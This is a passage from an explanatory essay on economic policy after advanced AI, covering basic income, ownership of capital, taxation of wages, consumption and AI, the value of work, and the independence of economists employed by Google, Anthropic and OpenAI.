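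A fixed guarantee would gradually fall behind average income. In the ten-adult economy, 12,000 was 20% of average income before AI, and it is 10% after output doubles. Recipients could still buy as much of most goods, but they would be increasingly outbid for houses and anything else in limited supply. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying a basic income to income from capital, so that it grows as owners of capital get richer. That would also cut the payment in a crash, when people would need it most, unless the government saved in good years.

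Taxes and payments can reach the people who have lost work, but central banks could not do the same because an interest rate applies to everyone. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek calls monetary policy a "blunt instrument" when lost jobs reduce demand in particular parts of the economy.

### Who should control the capital?

A government that relies on owners' profits must choose between taxing those profits and changing who the owners are. Trammell and Ho (2026) argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that this choice is the main difference between the best-known schemes. They rank the schemes by how much control of capital each gives to citizens, rather than by how much money each raises for the government.

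Of the three policies, universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives citizens the least power over firms. They can vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms that do business in the country. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also owns shares and uses the returns for the public. As a shareholder, it can influence firms from inside and collect dividends wherever they move. Alaska's fund pays citizens directly, while Norway's supports public services. With universal basic capital, people own the assets, so they, rather than the state, vote as shareholders and receive the dividends.

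To make the principle clear, Trammell and Ho add an option at each end of the list. At one end, the rich give money away. At the other, each citizen owns some equipment and can switch it off or even destroy it, much as workers can go on strike. They admit that such "kill switches" sound cartoonish and that bad ones would be dangerous.

Control matters because the welfare state may have depended on workers' usefulness. Industry needed literate people gathered in cities, and those people could strike if they were ignored. If owners no longer need workers, they may stop supporting payments to them. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since developed countries already make large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people, whose labour the market values little. That is a fair reply, but the elderly are a weaker example than they seem, because most of them worked for decades,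 their working children support the transfers, and nearly everyone expects to need them. People who had never been able to find paid work would have a less secure claim.

A negative income tax gives citizens cash but no shares, so it belongs with basic income at the low end of this ranking. Of the four criteria Jacobs and Imas chose, agency is the one on which their recommendation looks weakest.

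People who wanted more control could buy shares with their payments. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to make that choice for them. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from the political power of a few rich owners. And a large fund might invest at lower cost, or in private companies that small savers can't invest in. The second reason is the most specific to AGI, because when a person sells shares to pay for a holiday, the resulting concentration of ownership also affects other people.

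In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue for giving everyone an ownership stake in AI. The stake would have to be large. At a return of 4% a year, an adult would need shares worth 300,000 to receive 12,000 a year. In the ten-adult economy, those shares would total 3 million, five times the original national income, and somebody would have to give them up or be paid for them. If returns reached 20%, a stake of 60,000 would be enough. In his slides, Korinek ties the interest rate after AGI to how fast the machine economy can grow, so high returns are possible, but savers can't count on them.

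Ownership is also very unequal to begin with. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues report values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. A scheme that only encouraged people to save would have a large existing gap to close.

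A sovereign wealth fund avoids some of these problems, since the state can build it up over decades and citizens can't sell their part of it. The main objection is that it gives politicians a great deal of economic power, and they might spend the money early or use its shareholder votes to help their friends. Citizens would control the capital only to the extent that they controlled the government. But a fund that buys foreign shares may be one of the few ways for a country with no AI companies to get part of the profits. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within such a country is the same whether the gains go to foreigners or to AI systems acting for themselves.

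### What should governments tax?

All of these schemes need revenue, and most governments now raise much of theirs from wages. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine how this could affect US federal debt. They consider policy responses to each of their long-term scenarios, which combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for capital.

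Such combinations are needed because economic growth raises tax revenue, while a shift of income from wages to capital can lower it. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. In an economy of 100 where workers receive 60, it collects 18 + 6, or 24. If output doubles and workers receive only 40, it collects 12 + 24, or 36. Revenue rises by half but falls from 24% to 18% of national income. That would be enough if the government's costs stayed fixed, but pensions and public salaries tend to rise with incomes, and more people would be claiming support. If output did not grow and workers' share fell to the same 20%, revenue would drop from 24 to 18. Dynan and colleagues describe the nature, timing and size of the changes as highly uncertain, so a plan that balances the budget only with rapid growth would be risky.

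Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood divide the tax problem into two stages. In the first, AI replaces much human work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments could then move from taxing wages to taxing consumption. Returning the money equally would address most of the usual objection, which is that a consumption tax hurts poor people because they spend nearly everything they have. With a 20% tax, someone who spends 15,000 pays 3,000 and someone who spends 150,000 pays 30,000. If each gets half of the total back, the poorer person receives 16,500 and ends up 13,500 ahead.

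In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and also use a growing part of it, such as to build more computers and power stations. People's consumption is then too small a tax base, so governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting the tax rate to harvesting. If machines worth 100 grow by 20% a year, taking 5 a year leaves growth of 15 and a larger harvest later, while taking 20 stops growth. The right amount depends on how much people care about the future. The comparison assumes that governments could still collect taxes from systems that do most of the economy's work, which is the assumption most open to doubt.

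The surcharge that Irwin, Wu and Barez recommend in *Token Taxes* could start much sooner. It depends on usage and applies at the point of sale, so a country with no AI companies could collect it on what its residents buy, but could not collect a tax on the developer's profits. However, tokens are a poor measure of value. If a better model drafts the same contract with half as many tokens, the revenue halves although the contract is worth just as much. Economists also generally dislike taxes on things that firms use in production, since firms may switch to a costlier method to avoid the tax.

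The leading AI companies have also made proposals, in which they have an obvious interest. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments might need to fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*. A tax on AI developers could miss much of the income. If competition keeps the price of AI low, the profits may go to the owners of chips and robots, as Growiec and colleagues expect. A capital gains tax has a different problem, because owners normally pay it only when they sell, and the richest can often put off selling.

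Amodei also supports two measures for the transition. Tax incentives would reward employers who avoid layoffs, although a government would inevitably pay for many jobs that were never at risk. Wage insurance would compensate people who have to take a lower-paid job. A policy that covered half the loss would pay 6,000 a year to someone whose salary fell from 40,000 to 28,000. Imas fears that people will gradually move into worse jobs, and wage insurance suits that problem better than unemployment benefit does, but it helps only people who can find another job.

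In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. It has announced investments of $350 million, of which $200 million will pay for research trials and evaluations of promising policies. That is useful for testing ideas but tiny beside the cost of a national income scheme. In a separate survey of nine categories of policy ideas, Anthropic says it doesn't know which policies will prove best. OpenAI's 2026 plan, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, puts more emphasis on ownership. It proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and a shift of taxation from labour towards capital. The fund raises the same questions as any sovereign fund, above all who pays for the first shares and who votes with them.

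Growiec and colleagues conclude that in an economy where AI can do all essential work, the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are universal basic capital and a basic income funded by taxes on capital. Nearly all income in their framework would then go to physical capital, so a policy that doesn't touch this income would have little to redistribute. By their formula, a 30% tax on capital income, redistributed equally, would cut the part of income variance due to capital by about half, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. They treat investment as given, so the calculation doesn't account for the usual objection that owners would save less or move their capital abroad.

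The negative income tax could be funded by any of these taxes, because it specifies only who gets the money. A phased strategy would therefore also need to change the source of revenue in stages, from taxes on wages to taxes on consumption and then on capital. The shift to capital is the most urgent to prepare, since wages could fall faster than a legislature can write a new tax code.

### What income support cannot replace

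The DeepMind Institute has also published *What is work for?*, an essay on wellbeing and the value of work in the age of AGI. In the Google DeepMind review *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) gather the evidence on that subject from people who already live without ordinary jobs. They call purely material measures such as basic income valuable but "highly insufficient".

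Losing a job harms people more than the lost pay would explain. It lowers their satisfaction with life and damages their mental and physical health, although their day-to-day mood often holds up. The harm tends to grow the longer they are out of work. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. In a recent American poll, 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

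Retired people are the obvious counterexample. They generally report high wellbeing if they chose to stop working, and volunteering helps protect them from losing a sense of purpose. They are a hopeful but imperfect precedent, because they can look back on a career and nobody expects them to work. Expectations seem to matter a good deal, since unemployed people's wellbeing can rise when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same.

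If nearly everyone stopped working, the shame of having no job might fade in the same way. Chan and colleagues expect the old norms to persist in the short term, especially if AI takes some people's jobs but not their neighbours'. An early, uneven wave of job losses could therefore be worse for wellbeing than a later, larger one, even if people received the same payments.

Governments could provide jobs as well as money. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Chan and colleagues find that such jobs can sustain high wellbeing but also lead people to refuse lower-paid private work and make them dependent on the state.

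In the short run, a negative income tax gives people more choice, because a guaranteed income lets them leave or turn down a bad job. Over time, it could make them dependent on the state. Chan and colleagues compare this to relying on a spouse's income, which can work well if the arrangement suits the person but makes it harder to leave an unhappy relationship and leaves them exposed if the money stops. Someone who lives on state payments cannot easily leave the state, which is a reason to own some of the capital even when the payments are generous.

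## How far can an AI company's economists be relied on?

The economists who recommend a negative income tax after AGI work for Google, which sells AI and rents out compute. Google would probably owe a good deal of the tax that funded the policy, whatever form that tax took. Its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI also employ economists, and OpenAI has already had a public dispute with one of them.

### Economists at three companies

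Google has another group of economists besides Imas's, the AI & Economy Research Program. One of its members, Zanna Iscenko, leads work on AI and the economy in the office of Google's chief economist, according to *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026). The two groups worked together on a large study of how people use Google's AI, *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026). Its eighteen authors include Imas, Jacobs and James Manyika, a director of the DeepMind Institute. The study covers nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April. It finds that people use AI in most occupations, but for only 21% of the tasks in a typical one. Google publishes the findings but lets only a small team of researchers see the final dataset.

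Peter McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics, according to *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, an interview transcript from The Transcript Desk. The company's economists belong to the Anthropic Institute, which launched in March 2026 under co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic recruited Anton Korinek to lead research there on how transformative AI could change economic activity. According to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), it has since hired Charles Jones, so leading figures on both sides of the dispute about explosive growth now work for the same company. The team's main product is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude, and outsiders can view the data. Anthropic's *Economics* page also lists studies of robots' abilities and of AI agents that trade on people's behalf.

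Ronnie Chatterji, on leave from Duke University, is OpenAI's chief economist. His team studies how people use ChatGPT and which jobs AI puts at risk, and it releases some data through its OpenAI Signals programme. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) also launched an Economic Research Exchange, which lets selected outsiders work with its usage data.

### Why work inside a company?

Outside economists usually study AI late. The Danish pay records, for example, stop in December 2024. Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study of young American workers, chose to stay at Stanford. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay with Frazier (2026), he acknowledges that staff at AI companies use models months ahead of the public's. For each day the median OpenAI researcher works, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work. An economist there can watch a workplace reorganise around agents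 before most employers have tried them.

Usage data can also reveal what payroll records miss. Axios' *Google* (2026) reported that Google's researchers found more AI use by electricians and car mechanics than they had expected, often with photographs or video. About 86% of conversations were unrelated to paid work.

An inside economist may also be able to influence the technology. Anthropic hired Zoë Hitzig, who wrote with Brynjolfsson about AI and centralised firms, to connect its economic research to the training of its models. In that job she can argue to the people who train the models, and not just in published papers as an outsider can, that AI should be designed to help workers. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether those people listen to her.

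### Reasons for doubt

An AI company has an interest in what its economists find, but different findings can serve that interest. Evidence that AI is not replacing people reassures regulators, while evidence that it soon could may excite investors. The most convenient conclusion is that AI has changed little so far but will change a great deal later. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, published in April 2026, warns against "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". The DeepMind model also gives a reason why AI has changed little so far and could change a great deal later. This doesn't make the view wrong, and outside researchers using Danish and American data have also found little effect on total employment. Their data can't test the long-run prediction, so readers depend most on the judgement of the companies' economists for that part.

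Selective publication can mislead even if every published study is accurate. Suppose a company's economists run twenty studies, and half of them find that AI harms workers. If the company publishes eight of the reassuring studies and two that found harm, readers see harm in a fifth of its studies instead of half, and they couldn't detect this from the papers. Tiku notes that employees of social platforms, including Google's YouTube, have alleged or leaked evidence that companies kept research on possible harm to users private.

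Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that academics who had joined tech companies sent him policy papers their new employers would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so nobody can check the claim or tie it to a particular one. He is also not neutral, because he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and employees of other AI firms.

Critics quoted by 404 Media suspected that planning for AGI is a way to advertise it. The DeepMind group argues that today's AI agents work together badly, which in some respects makes its work poor advertising. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, has a more convincing complaint. She told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future "where every worker gets automated one day" and neglect other harms, such as worse jobs or employers who use AI as permission to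 restructure. DeepMind's job advert, with its call to go "beyond near-term impacts", is open to the same criticism. Imas worries about people drifting into worse jobs, but his group's model is poorly suited to studying that.

AI companies are also hiring the people best able to check their work, which leaves fewer outsiders to do it. Much of the theory of post-AGI economies comes from Korinek, Jones and Restrepo, who all now have roles at Anthropic. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that even the prospect of such a job can narrow what academics study and recommend. He said most people on the floor of his old office at MIT had some thought of working at Anthropic in the future.

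### The dispute at OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that the company had become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Cunningham now works on measuring AI capabilities at the nonprofit METR.

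OpenAI denied the accusation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't answer Cunningham, because economists who had to wait until OpenAI had a solution before describing a problem would describe fewer problems.

Both press accounts rely on a single WIRED investigation that used unnamed sources, and Gizmodo does not identify a particular study that OpenAI blocked. Some of the background is on the record. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 and wrote publicly that the limits on publishing had "become too much". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its economists under Chatterji. By December 2025 Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose job includes defending the company in public.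 An economist in that reporting line has reason to expect trouble over an unwelcome finding, even if nobody forbids publishing it.

OpenAI has published unwelcome numbers since then. Its April 2026 jobs report put 18% of jobs at high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. In the introduction, which Morningstar quoted, Chatterji stressed that exposure to AI is "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs face disruption. He is right, though the point also makes the report sound milder. The report is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't suppress all bad news, but it can't show how many other findings went unpublished.

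Google's best-known dispute of this kind concerned a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that it had accepted Gebru's resignation, while she said she had been fired. The case predates the merger that created Google DeepMind, and Imas's group works under different managers, but it shows that Google has been willing to intervene in a paper about its own technology.

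Anthropic's Clark has said that the company publishes data even when they reflect badly on AI. In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), the company also said that taxes on AI deserve serious study, although they would cut its own revenue. Anthropic risks little by saying so while no such tax is close to becoming law. The same list of ideas includes faster permits for data centres, which would benefit Anthropic.

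### What outsiders can check at DeepMind

*Organizing Intelligence* is the group's easiest work to check, because other economists can follow the proofs and a reader with a calculator can reproduce many of the figures in the main example. Google's interests could affect the choice of assumptions, which proofs can't test, but not whether the proofs are valid.

Two of the model's assumptions suit a company that sells AI. The first is that firms can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price, so no supplier has power over the market. The second is that the giant firm that takes over an industry breaks even instead of overcharging. Economists often simplify in this way, and Imas and colleagues state both assumptions openly. But a competition regulator would want to know whether a company like Google could restrict the supply of AI to keep its price up, and the model assumes that no supplier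 can. Jackson and Kanik studied that question, which is a good reason to read outside work alongside the group's.

Some of the results run against Google's interest. A warning that one AI firm could take over a whole market gives governments a reason to watch large AI companies closely. In the main example, minimal AGI cuts coders' and writers' pay by 30%, a result that campaigners against AI could accurately quote. The negative income tax is harder to classify because Google's share of the cost would depend on which taxes funded it.

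The disclaimers on the paper and on the DeepMind Institute's website mean that Google is not committed to the economists' views, but they don't cover whether anyone at Google reviewed the work before release or could have stopped it. Legg, who oversees the group, is a co-author, so at least one senior person had a say in the content. Imas and colleagues thank several outside economists, including Joshua Gans and Andrea Prat, for conversations and suggestions. Their suggestions are useful, but independent reviewers would also be free to recommend rejecting the paper.

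Google's usage study is much harder to check, and its main finding about jobs is more convenient for Google. Iscenko and colleagues write that they "do not find evidence" that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. In non-routine cognitive work, such as creative design, users tried to automate a task from start to finish in under 10% of conversations. But the detailed data exclude Gemini Enterprise, agentic coding and paid use of the Gemini API, through which companies build Google's AI into their own software. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would probably use products like these, so its use would not appear in the detailed data.

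The gap could greatly change the measured rate of automation. Suppose 10 out of 100 conversations in a chatbot app automate a task, and 200 out of 400 interactions through business products do too. The automation rate is 10% for the app alone and 42% for the two combined.

Scott Strand, one of the lead authors, told Axios that using the business data "wasn't even an option", because Google keeps no logs for those products. The paper lists the missing data among its limitations, and adds that the study can provide little evidence on whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring. Even so, Tiku found that headlines in major news outlets repeated the conclusion that AI is helping workers, not replacing them. Mishkin objects that no amount of usage data could support that conclusion, because a worker's conversations with a chatbot don't show whether the employer is redesigning the whole process to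 do without the worker.

Anthropic's first usage study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), gave a very different impression, classing 43% of use as automation. The difference may come partly from definitions. Handa and colleagues counted a request as automation if the AI fulfilled it with minimal human involvement, whereas Google's researchers treat partial drafting as collaboration. Someone who asks for two paragraphs of a report and pastes them in could fall into either category. To check whether definitions explain the difference, outsiders would need to apply one definition to both sets of conversations, and users' privacy is a good reason not to give them access.

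Where Google does publish its inputs, readers can catch problems. The study's summary values half an hour a week saved at home at about $100 billion a year in the United States. The main text values an hour at $12.02 and its totals imply about 266 million adults, which works out to $83 billion.

### Safeguards from other fields

The American Economic Association requires authors in its journals to disclose who paid for their work and whether anyone had the right to review it before release. AI companies could easily add a sentence to the end of each paper saying whether anyone had that right. Readers of *Organizing Intelligence* would learn more from that sentence than from the existing disclaimer.

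Disclosure doesn't reveal studies that were never published. Medical journals address this by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before the first patient enrols, so that others can notice if the results don't appear. Google could similarly set the dates and main measures of its usage study in advance. According to Axios, it plans a series but has not decided how often to publish, so it could delay an edition with bad news.

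Google brought in two respected outside economists, Diane Coyle and David Autor, who both contributed to the study and reviewed it. Coyle also wrote a comment that appears in it. They probably improved the study, but their reviews were not independent because they had helped to produce it.

Outside researchers can do more if they can analyse the data themselves. OpenAI (2026) offers each project in its Exchange $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, which comes to $70,000 over six months. Researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and never see conversations. They control the design and analysis, but must share interim findings and submit their work to an OpenAI review before publishing. The review covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last is broad enough to justify almost any objection. A safer contract would give OpenAI a fixed period to remove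 private information, after which the researcher could publish regardless.

OpenAI's first group of listed researchers includes Anders Humlum, co-author of the Danish study, who had previously worked with official records that no AI company controlled. If he or another member of the group finds serious harm in OpenAI's own data and publishes it without trouble, that will be better evidence of independence than any promise in the terms.

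Funding can also come from a body at one remove from the AI company. The OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Econ Lab* advert describes an initial $250 million for work on the economic future, including a small lab to study transformative AI. That is 25 times the $10 million that Anthropic announced in 2025 for its own programme of research and events. But the foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's. The head of the lab will also choose which projects to fund and which to discontinue. For the research to be independent, the funder would have to give up some of that control, for example by letting a university panel choose the projects. Casper, who has vowed never to work for a big tech company, said he would accept AI companies' money if it came through a third party.

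Imas, Jones and Korinek are all on leave from their universities, which gives them a more personal safeguard. A professor with a secure job to return to can more easily refuse a manager who asks for a softer conclusion, although company shares may make refusing harder. Korinek also keeps some of his work formally separate. In his Bank of England slides, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), he said that the research came from the University of Virginia and the views were his own. He still co-directs an initiative on the economics of transformative AI at the university, according to Cole. The right to return protects the economist better than it protects the public, because the economist may have to leave the data and unpublished papers behind.
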